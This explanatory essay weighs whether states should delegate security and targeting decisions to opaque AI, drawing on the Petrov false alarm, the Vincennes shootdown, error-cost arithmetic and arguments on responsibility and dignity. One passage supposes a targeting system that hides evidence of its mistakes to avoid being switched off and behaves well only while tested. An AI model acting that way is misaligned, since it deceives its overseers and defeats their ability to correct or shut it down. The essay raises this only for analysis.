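# Should states delegate security decisions to AI systems that no one fully understands?

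## What is being delegated, and how people and machines go wrong

A security decision is a decision by a state to watch, stop, detain, punish or attack someone in the name of safety. Police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and soldiers make such decisions every day, and for several decades states have been delegating parts of them to machines. Delegation can range from software giving advice that an official may ignore to a weapon picking its own target. Much of the newer software learns its behaviour from data, and nobody, including its makers, can fully explain how it gets from a given input to a given output. Critics see that as a good reason to keep it away from decisions about force and liberty. Defenders point to the record of the officials who would otherwise decide. The two sides still cite two incidents from the 1980s, which predate modern AI.

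### Petrov and the Vincennes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow at the control centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite system for detecting missile launches. The system reported one American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. According to a case study by Chatham House, a British think tank, that rating made Petrov more suspicious. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the computer, and he did not think the warning could be that reliable under the conditions. He looked for confirmation from radar and telescopes and found none. He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles from one base. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50.

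He was right. The probable cause, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, was that the sun, one satellite and the American missile fields in Montana had lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

The popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world* (2022), published on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Pavel Podvig argues that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and that at least three layers of assessment sat above Petrov's centre. Soviet forces would also have waited for nuclear detonations before launching. On a warning alone, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces. Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision took courage, and adds that nobody knows what would have happened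 if he had confirmed the attack. The case is therefore good evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, but much weaker evidence that a lone person's intuition is the safeguard to rely on, since the Soviet system had other checks, including a rule about detonations that required no intuition.

In the second case, people made the mistake. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at what the crew took for an attacking F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with some 290 people on board. The data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons, were correct.

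How correct is a point on which summaries go wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in endorsing it that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". What the system held was the raw material for an identification, and the crew's picture departed from it:

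| | In the Aegis data | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout; about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Falling in the last half-minute before the decision |
| Transponder reply | Only code 6760, in the mode civil aircraft use | Also code 1100 in a military mode, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | Not something the system could determine | F-14 |

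Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, traced the military code to a setting on a separate device for querying transponders. An operator queried the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners share with fighters. The device picked up replies only from within a window that someone had to move by hand, and the window stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and freak atmospheric conditions carried the reply to the ship, where the operator announced that the airliner was an F-14.

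The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer began reporting over the ship's internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, while his own screen showed it climbing. The captain's large display could not show altitude. His air-defence adviser could have read the altitude from his own console but passed on the spoken report, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is convinced of an attack distorts the data to fit that belief. The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the speedboats.

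Fogarty concluded that a captain relying on the system's data alone "might not have engaged". That is a careful phrase, and the officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought not. Without the F-14 label the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Iranian military aircraft had flown civil air routes and used civil codes before. If Crowe was right, a machine following the same rules might have fired too, and the fault lay partly in the rules. (Crowe had his own stake in the matter. As the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* set out, he had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.)

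*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the shootdown as harm from a bias against the automation. That account is only partly right. The adviser never looked at the Aegis data, so he did not consider and reject them, and the chain of events began when an operator trusted another machine's reading too much.

### Four degrees of delegation

Oko raised an alarm, and officers handled the rest. Aegis tracked the target and guided the missiles. States can delegate more than they did to either system, and what they delegate determines who, if anyone, can stop a machine's error before it harms someone.

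**Decision-support systems** analyse data and recommend something to a person who formally decides. The American Maven Smart System, for example, combines sensor data and intelligence to help commanders find targets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, twenty people using it in one army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had needed more than two thousand. A state can begin a military operation because of advice that its officials were free to ignore. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report by an analyst using AI. The analyst's report was wrong about the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone noticed the error.

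**The machine acts only on approval.** This arrangement is called "human in the loop". The Vincennes worked this way that day. Aegis was tracking the target and the missiles were ready, but the captain had to turn a key to fire them.

**The machine acts unless vetoed.** Here a person "on the loop" watches and can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships use as a last defence against missiles, can work this way. The Vincennes carried two. One was out of order that morning, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so the crew had vetoed it in advance. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons allowed supervised systems to defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but not to select human beings as targets.

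**The machine acts alone.** Harpy-class loitering munitions circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it. The people who launch them do not confirm the target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-class munitions as weapons that states have fielded for decades and that can engage targets without a person firing each shot, under defined conditions. Aegis and Patriot are on the list because their crews can change how much they delegate by switching modes, so knowing that a ship has Aegis is not enough to know whether a person or the system decides to fire.

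Official definitions blur these distinctions. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts supervised weapons in a separate category because an operator can monitor and halt them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the term for having no settled meaning. The wording may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

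### What makes a learned system opaque

Programmers wrote the rules that Oko and Aegis followed. Engineers could find out why Oko failed, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that they rewrote the program to filter out such reflections. Investigators could also replay the tapes of the Vincennes crew's failure second by second.

Developers build a learned system differently, by giving it many examples, such as images with and without weapons. A training procedure compares each output with the right answer and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the system, called weights, so that the next output comes closer. After enough rounds, the system sorts images well, even though no one has written down what counts as a weapon. Whatever serves as the rule is spread across millions or billions of weights, and an engineer cannot get a description like "long, dark and held at the shoulder"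 by reading them.

Its makers can still test it by running it on new images and measuring its error rate. But they cannot learn from the test why the system made any particular error, or which unfamiliar situations will cause the next one. A system is opaque when people can observe its outputs but nobody can fully explain how it produces them.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two sources of opacity. One is practical. An expert might follow any single step, but there are too many steps to follow, and developers may retrain the model before a review of the old version is finished. The other is more fundamental, since the internal layers may have no meaning that a person can identify and connect to the task. They also stress that opacity depends on who is looking. The Vincennes case supports this, because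 engineers understood that the listening window did not follow the aircraft, while the operator, in the middle of a battle, acted as if it did.

Their example shows how opacity and delegation interact. A system flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons hidden in its training. If the system only advises, a guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing. If it controls a weapon that acts on its own, the same error kills someone. The example assumes that the guard checks the video carefully. The guard may not, because of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

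### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is when a harmless thing is treated as a threat, and a miss is when a real threat isn't flagged. Most detection systems give each person or event a score and raise an alarm if it is above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold can reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses, and vice versa.

Suppose a system scores 1,000 aircraft from 0 to 100, and 10 of them are hostile. The share of real threats among everything examined is the base rate, here 1%. With the threshold at 80 the system flags 8 of the hostile aircraft and 20 harmless ones: 2 misses, 20 false alarms. Lower the threshold to 60 and it might flag 9 hostile aircraft and 60 harmless ones. The operator has bought one fewer miss with 40 more false alarms. (Most of the alarms are false at either setting, simply because harmless aircraft are so much more common.)

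People have thresholds too. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the ship never fired in its own defence, which was a miss. Afterwards American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the pressures on the captain of the Vincennes, who fired too soon fourteen months later.

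Base rates are easy to misjudge from experience on the job. US Department of Defense investigators found that American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. A crew relying on that experience would think airliners were rare, yet more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

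### Shared errors, and systems that go rogue

A shared error is a mistake that many decisions have in common because they rest on the same model, data or sensor. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in a hundred tries, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together about once in ten thousand tries. But if the same thing fools both, that rises to about once in a hundred, and the second sensor increases confidence without making false alarms any less likely.

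The five missiles Oko reported were all the result of one error. Each new launch looked like further evidence, but it was only another patch of cloud reflecting sunlight into the same satellite. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union apparently responded the next year by adding a satellite that watched the missile fields from a very different angle, so that one reflection could not cause a false alarm in both. People share errors too. Three others on watch aboard the Vincennes backed the false report that the aircraft was descending, and Crowe doubted that they had reached that view independently.

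A single software fault can cause a large number of errors. In the British Post Office scandal, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita summarise, one faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. One bad program could produce hundreds of cases, whereas it would have been a strange coincidence for hundreds of branch managers to be separately dishonest. A state that replaces a thousand officials, each with different blind spots, with copies of one model may well make fewer errors in total, but the remaining errors will tend to occur in the same kinds of case.

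All of these are failures at a task that someone set. Oko's designers wanted it to detect missiles, and it did so badly. A system goes rogue when it pursues goals its operators did not set. A targeting system that mistakes a school for a barracks has failed at its task, but it has gone rogue if it withholds evidence of its mistakes so that its operators will not switch it off. Keating makes the same distinction between the Chinese ship incident, in which people made a bad decision with the help of AI, and fears of superintelligent software that decides for itself. The two problems need different remedies. Testing on known cases will expose many ordinary failures, but a system with its own goals might behave well only while it is being tested.

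People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what a state should do. Some would delegate a security decision wherever the machine errs less than the officials it replaces. Others would require a person who understands the decision well enough to refuse it and who answers for it afterwards. Others think the amount of power matters more than who holds it, and would limit and divide that power so that no single official or machine could misdirect all of it.

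## The case for letting the machine decide where it errs less

A border guard who detains the wrong traveller takes away some of that person's liberty, and one who lets a bomber through gets people killed. If a machine makes fewer of these errors, or less harmful ones, a state that leaves the decision to the guard accepts extra deaths and wrongful detentions. The people harmed can fairly ask what anyone gained in return, and the fact that a human decided is a weak answer.

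Hardly anyone disputes that errors in security decisions take lives and liberty. Whether machines make fewer of them has to be measured, and the answer differs from task to task. The argument also depends on two assumptions that are easier to overlook. The first is that somebody can count the errors, including the very rare ones, and judge how much harm each does. The second is that nothing else about the decision, such as whether anybody can explain it to the person it harmed, matters as much as the errors.

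### Putting numbers on it

Let p be the base rate, f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm) and m the miss rate (the share of real threats that don't). Let c_F be the cost of one false alarm and c_M the cost of one miss. The expected cost per case, meaning the average over a great many cases, is

c_F·f·(1−p) + c_M·m·p

The first half is the loss from false alarms, and the second half is the loss from misses. At a hypothetical checkpoint, one person in a thousand carries a weapon (p = 0.001), a needless search counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a missed weapon counts as a loss of 1,000.

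| | False alarms | Misses | Rare disaster | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human guards (f = 5%, m = 30%) | 0.05 | 0.30 | – | about 0.35 |
| Machine (f = 2%, m = 10%) | 0.02 | 0.10 | – | about 0.12 |
| Same machine, with a one-in-a-million failure costing 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | about 1.12 |

For every million people screened, the guards search about 50,000 needlessly and miss 300 weapons, while the machine searches about 20,000 needlessly and misses 100. The machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it performs better however one weighs them.

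The result reverses in the last row. If the machine fails disastrously once in a million cases, it does three times as much harm as the guards, even though its everyday record is unchanged. To do less harm than they do, it would have to fail that way less than about once in 4.3 million cases, and a trial on a few thousand people would almost certainly not reveal the difference between those two rates.

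A defender of delegation can reply, correctly, that people cause disasters too, so a fair comparison would add a figure for disasters to the guards' row as well. The machine's figure could still be larger, because copies of one model share their errors. Clustering alone doesn't raise the average, since a hundred misses on one day add as much to it as a hundred spread over a year. But an attacker who finds a blind spot can send all his people through it, and the machine will then miss close to 100% of them instead of 10%.

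The argument is therefore strongest where even the machine's worst error would do little harm. A machine that can only order bag searches cannot do enormous damage, however strangely it fails, but we can't assume the same of one that controls missiles.

### The opacity of human minds

Many people would object to letting a machine decide even if it had never made a mistake, because nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions. A committee of the British House of Lords took roughly this position in 2018. It opposed letting any AI system substantially affect a person's life without "a full and satisfactory explanation", even if that meant delaying some uses.

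Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call it a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people. Officials give reasons for their decisions, but they often come up with those reasons afterwards, and the reasons may not match what produced the decision. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and then cite the applicant's finances. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity sways judges about as much as jurors, even though judges try to ignore it. We don't expect judges to explain their decisions by describing what happened in their brains. If brief, ordinary reasons are good enough from a person, similar reasons should be good enough from a machine. Demanding to see its inner workings could keep a more accurate system out of use.

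This position is narrower than it may sound. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and object only to the kind of explanation that regulators have in mind. They argue that built-in bias is a smaller problem for machines than for people, but they exclude tools designed to inflict harm and give lethal autonomous weapons as the example. Anyone who uses the argument to defend such weapons is taking it further than they did.

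In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this settles the question, because human opacity is familiar. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so people have long experience of how one another's hidden processes go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so their hidden processes may produce decisions that no human would make. If they could also give plausible reasons afterwards, that would make the problem worse, since the reasons could hide the strangeness. Hill adds that he would not trust a new and fast-changing kind of human either, so he applies the same standard to both.

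This matters less for a scanner that can only flag bags than for software that plans operations, because a strange inner process can affect the scanner's output in only a few ways. Human uniformity also has a drawback, because people under stress tend to fail alike, as several of the Vincennes crew did. But psychologists have studied such failures for decades, and navies can train against them.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give a different reason for asking more of machines than of people. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. One faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and the automatic stability system pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of ordinary reasons, such as that the system "believed" the nose was too high, would not help an engineer, who needs to know that the design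 relied on a single sensor. People bear more responsibility for what is inside a machine than for what is inside a brain, because they choose how the machine is built. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the stricter standard for machines as a default that a large enough benefit could override.

In their example, engineers could inspect the software's design. With a learned system, investigators might find the bad sensor and still not learn why the model relied on it. The crash is good evidence that design-level explanations are valuable, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a state should give up to have them.

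### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors routinely use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain how it works. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

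London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, a tested record is a better guide than a convincing explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

London's hardest case is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent asthmatics home because of the score could have killed them. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London thinks predicting who dies given the usual treatment was a legitimate task, and that the mistake would be to use the network for a different one. He would restrict each system to the exact task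 on which it has proved reliable, test it against existing practice in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

Police forces would find that rule hard to meet because their records show whom officers arrested, not who committed crimes. A system could predict arrests very accurately and still be wrong about who is dangerous. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that tools that rate African Americans as more likely to reoffend have probably learned from discriminatory policing.

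Security services also differ from clinics in that suspects cannot refuse arrest the way patients can usually refuse treatment. Enemies, unlike diseases, study trial results and change tactics, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems. Even in medicine, Blackman, reviewing the debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, though not the case against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

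London's argument works well for a task like reading baggage scans, which officials perform often and can check by opening the bag. It gives much less support to a commander who wants a machine to judge whether a radar track is the start of a war, because nobody can run a trial to test that judgment.

### Soldiers without fear or anger

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot does not seek revenge, and its designers can program it to hold fire when in doubt, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that such machines could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. Even if they made some mistakes, fewer civilians would die if they did better than people.

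Arkin says he does not favour lethal autonomous weapons and hopes never to see them used. But he considers the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", and he opposes an outright ban because it could rule out a way of reducing them. He limits his proposal to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. On these missions a machine would need only what he calls "bounded morality", meaning it keeps to moral standards in the situations it was designed for. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls his case for moral gains from autonomous weapons by far the most compelling.

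Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race to build superintelligent AI, grant that decisions in a crisis could be more rational if political leaders delegated them to AI. They also warn that AI might overlook things people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that in the Cuban missile crisis, a machine programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that officials avoided.

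Removing fear removes one cause of error, but it doesn't enable a robot to tell a farmer with a spade from a man with a rifle. Nor does it correct bad rules of engagement, which may have contributed to the mistake aboard the Vincennes. Complying with the law is also only a minimum standard. Wood and Rebera note that a targeting system can correctly identify a lawful target and still miss the reasons for sparing him.

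Arkin's comparison also leaves out a third option, a soldier who has the robot's sensors and can watch from safety. This soldier would have much less to fear, and a person would still make the decision. Even a large drop in the error rate can be offset if a state makes more of these decisions. At the invented figures above, a state would lose the whole gain if it used force three times as often because its own soldiers were no longer at risk.

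### Monitoring on a scale only machines could manage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a job that people could not do at all, unlike the jobs discussed so far, which officials already do. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states.

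In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Arresting them afterwards would be useless, so the state would have to stop each of them in advance.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon." Everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings as they arrive. When it detects something suspicious, it passes the recording to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a patrol. Human watchers could not replace the software, because even if each watched ten people at once in eight-hour shifts, the job would take nearly a third of the population. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per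 person per year, less than 1% of world output.

He does not claim that the world is vulnerable, or that anyone should build the panopticon all things considered, and he chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it operates. He favours starting with more modest measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology laboratories. But he also argues that a state could not build a reliable monitoring system in the days after a dangerous discovery, which is a reason to have one ready beforehand.

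The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he writes that he has yet to see data showing this, and he worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. His objection is a fair challenge to anyone who wants the system now, but it answers the hypothesis itself less well, because the hypothesis concerns inventions nobody has made yet.

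In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the number of would-be destroyers is not fixed, because totalitarian rule can produce them. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. In the formula, monitoring might therefore raise p. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but the possibility matters because Bostrom's scenario allows for almost no misses. Ćirković would start by mapping which technologies are dangerous, so that governments could act on those instead of on everyone.

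Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are concerned about who gets to define the danger. Security measures traditionally respond to a specific threat. Once they respond to mere possibilities of future harm, they have no obvious limit, and a powerful few may pursue their own interests in the name of humanity.

Bostrom's argument, like the last row of the table, multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. This reasoning counted against the machine in the table but supports it here. It can also be used against the panopticon, since a tyrant who captured it might keep power permanently. Nobody has good estimates of either probability, so the calculation can't show which danger is greater.

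### Who sets the cost of each error

The machine in the first example made both kinds of error less often than the guards, but real choices are often harder. Suppose another machine has a false-alarm rate of 10%, twice the guards' rate, but misses only 5% of weapons. If a missed weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, the average harm per case, measured in needless searches, is 0.15 for the machine and 0.35 for the guards. If it is only 100 times as bad, the averages are about 0.105 for the machine and 0.08 for the guards. The machine is the better choice only if the ratio is above about 200, and testing the machine cannot establish whether the right ratio is 100 or 1,000.

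The same ratio determines the best threshold. By this reasoning, raising an alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds c_F/(c_F + c_M). Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. That policy treats a missed plotter as about 100 times as bad as jailing an innocent person, which is low for the loss of a city. If the ratio is ten million instead, the threshold falls to about one in ten million. If one person in a million is a plotter, the average citizen is above that threshold and would be jailed. Nobody proposes this, but a state that wants to rule it out needs a limit from outside the formula, such as a rule that no one goes to prison on a probability alone.

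Average error rates also don't show who bears the errors. Zerilli and colleagues cite an analysis of detention decisions that found a conflict between safety and common definitions of fairness. Preventing as much violent crime as possible required a single detention threshold for everyone, but meeting those definitions required thresholds that varied by race. Human officials who follow structured rules face the same conflict.

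Officials have personal reasons to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. A missed attack can end a career, whereas most false alarms affect people with little influence. The passengers of Flight 655 had no say in the rules that American commanders received after the attack on the Stark.

Delegation could improve on human guards, who each apply a private threshold that nobody can look up. A machine's threshold is a number that a legislature could publish, debate and change. In practice, though, the choice may never reach a legislature. Zerilli and colleagues observed that government agencies mostly treated buying AI systems as a routine operational matter that did not need a minister's approval.

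## The case for keeping a person in the decision

Many people think an agency that buys a targeting system should settle who will answer for a wrongful death before one happens, by naming a person who makes the decision or can refuse it. An agency that treats the purchase as routine may not ask until somebody has died. Those who want a person in the decision give four main reasons: people understand context that the machine was not built to handle; somebody has to be answerable; a machine's decision to kill or jail someone wrongs that person, even if the decision is correct; and the law places its duties on people.

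Campaigners and officials often treat these reasons as one, but they have different consequences. Only some would lose their force if a machine made fewer errors than the officials it replaced. Some also require a person at the moment of decision, while a person much earlier in the process can satisfy the others.

### Context the machine was not built for

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. But he argues that a machine should never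 decide whether to fire in close combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and social cues to judge which. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor.

His story is an odd fit for his conclusion. The people on that ridge had the context and still got it wrong, and they agreed with one another while doing so. That is good evidence for better decision support, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done worse. (He also counts "structured airspace" among the easy environments, and the Vincennes shot down an airliner in a recognised air corridor.)

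Wood and Rebera argue more generally that good judgment cannot be reduced to rules, because if it could, developers would probably have coded those rules into their systems already. This is less convincing for learned systems, since nobody writes their rules and a network can pick up a pattern that no one can state. Their stronger point is that no training set can cover every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in range and did not shoot, partly because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands as he ran. The man was a lawful target, so sparing him would score no better than shooting him in a trial that counted only unlawful killings.

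The argument from context rests on a prediction that machines will make more errors than people in unfamiliar situations. It would fail if a machine did better than people in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, with shooting Orwell's soldier counted as an error. Until then, it supports keeping a person in the decision who is present and well informed and has time to think. It gives much less support for relying on an official who sees only the machine's summary. Whether such officials catch errors in practice is a separate, empirical question.

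### Someone to answer for it

Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines, nobody may be able to say that truthfully. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they know how it works and can control it. A learning machine gets its rules from experience, so neither may be able to predict its behaviour, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not predict or control. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

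Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. The programmers could not foresee everything the aircraft would learn, and they may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

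The usual reply is that the commander and the makers can be held responsible. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it will sometimes attack the wrong people risks their lives, and we blame people for reckless risks even if they didn't know exactly who would get hurt. Courts can also make manufacturers pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Wood and Rebera add that machines, strictly speaking, execute processes rather than make decisions, and that a person decided to start those processes. Sparrow's argument also depends on the machine being highly independent. A classifier that mistakes a spade for a rifle is more like an unreliable missile, and few people doubt that whoever fires one is responsible for where it lands.

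This reply works best against unreliable weapons. Recklessness means taking an unreasonable risk, and if a weapon has a better record than the soldiers it replaces, using it may be the most reasonable thing a commander can do. If it then kills a family, nobody has been reckless. The responsibility gap therefore widens as the weapon improves, which is a problem for anyone who hopes better engineering will close it.

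A state can still assign responsibility in advance, as navies do when they hold a captain answerable for a grounding that happened while he was asleep. But the person it picks may have had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. More complex software also makes it harder to pick the right person. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes battle-management systems in which interactions between components produce behaviour that nobody programmed. Such behaviour could corrupt the system's goals and pass unreliable intelligence to the weapons. The fault might lie with no particular component, and so with none of the teams that built them.

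Keeping a person in the decision does not guarantee accountability. The United States disciplined nobody for the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655, and in 1996 it agreed to compensate the families without admitting legal liability.

The demand for an answerable person would be weaker, but would not disappear, if a machine made fewer errors than people. Accountability is partly meant to make people careful, which matters less if the machine is already more reliable than careful people. A bereaved family can still reasonably want an explanation and an apology, however good the machine's overall record is. But if relying on people led to more deaths, it would be harder to tell the larger number of bereaved families that their relatives died so that there would be somebody to blame. Nor does accountability require a person to approve each strike, because the officer who chose to deploy the weapon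 can answer for it.

### The wrong done to the victim

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line". They described that line as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

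The dignity argument holds that killing a person is permissible, if ever, only when someone has recognised that the target is a human being, has judged that there is sufficient reason to kill him, and could have refused. A machine that matches a pattern and fires meets none of these conditions, so the victim dies without anybody having considered whether he should.

A critic can compare autonomous weapons to artillery, which is lawful even though a gunner who shells a map reference has no particular person in mind and may never learn who was there. The commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have thought just as hard about the area as the gunner did. Defenders of the argument need some difference between the two cases, and the best candidate is that an autonomous weapon selects among people. Sensor data can lead it to strike one man in a street and not another, whereas a shell does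 not select. This difference is real, but it is less clear why it should make the death worse for the man who dies.

The argument for keeping a person in the decision is stronger for detention than for combat, because most legal systems promise detainees a hearing, which nobody expects in the middle of a battle. At a hearing, the suspect can offer a reason that no one had thought of to somebody with the power to act on it. If a machine made the decision instead, he would lose that chance, even if the decision were correct.

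Of the four reasons, the dignity argument would most clearly still apply if machines were more accurate than people, because it covers correct decisions as well as mistakes. For the same reason, following it could mean accepting more deaths. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians in an operation and a machine would wrongly kill 10. A strict believer in the argument would have to send the soldiers, even though the civilians, if they did not know which of them would die, would have good reason to prefer the machine. A more moderate believer could hold that saving enough lives outweighs the loss of dignity, but the argument would then no longer rule out delegation.

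By the same argument, some arrangements that keep a person in the loop are also wrong, because an officer who spends only a few seconds approving each target on a long list has not considered any of the people on it.

### Duties that fall on people

The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. These duties assume a person who can weigh the harm against the advantage. There is no agreed standard for how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so somebody has to choose one before a machine can make the comparison.

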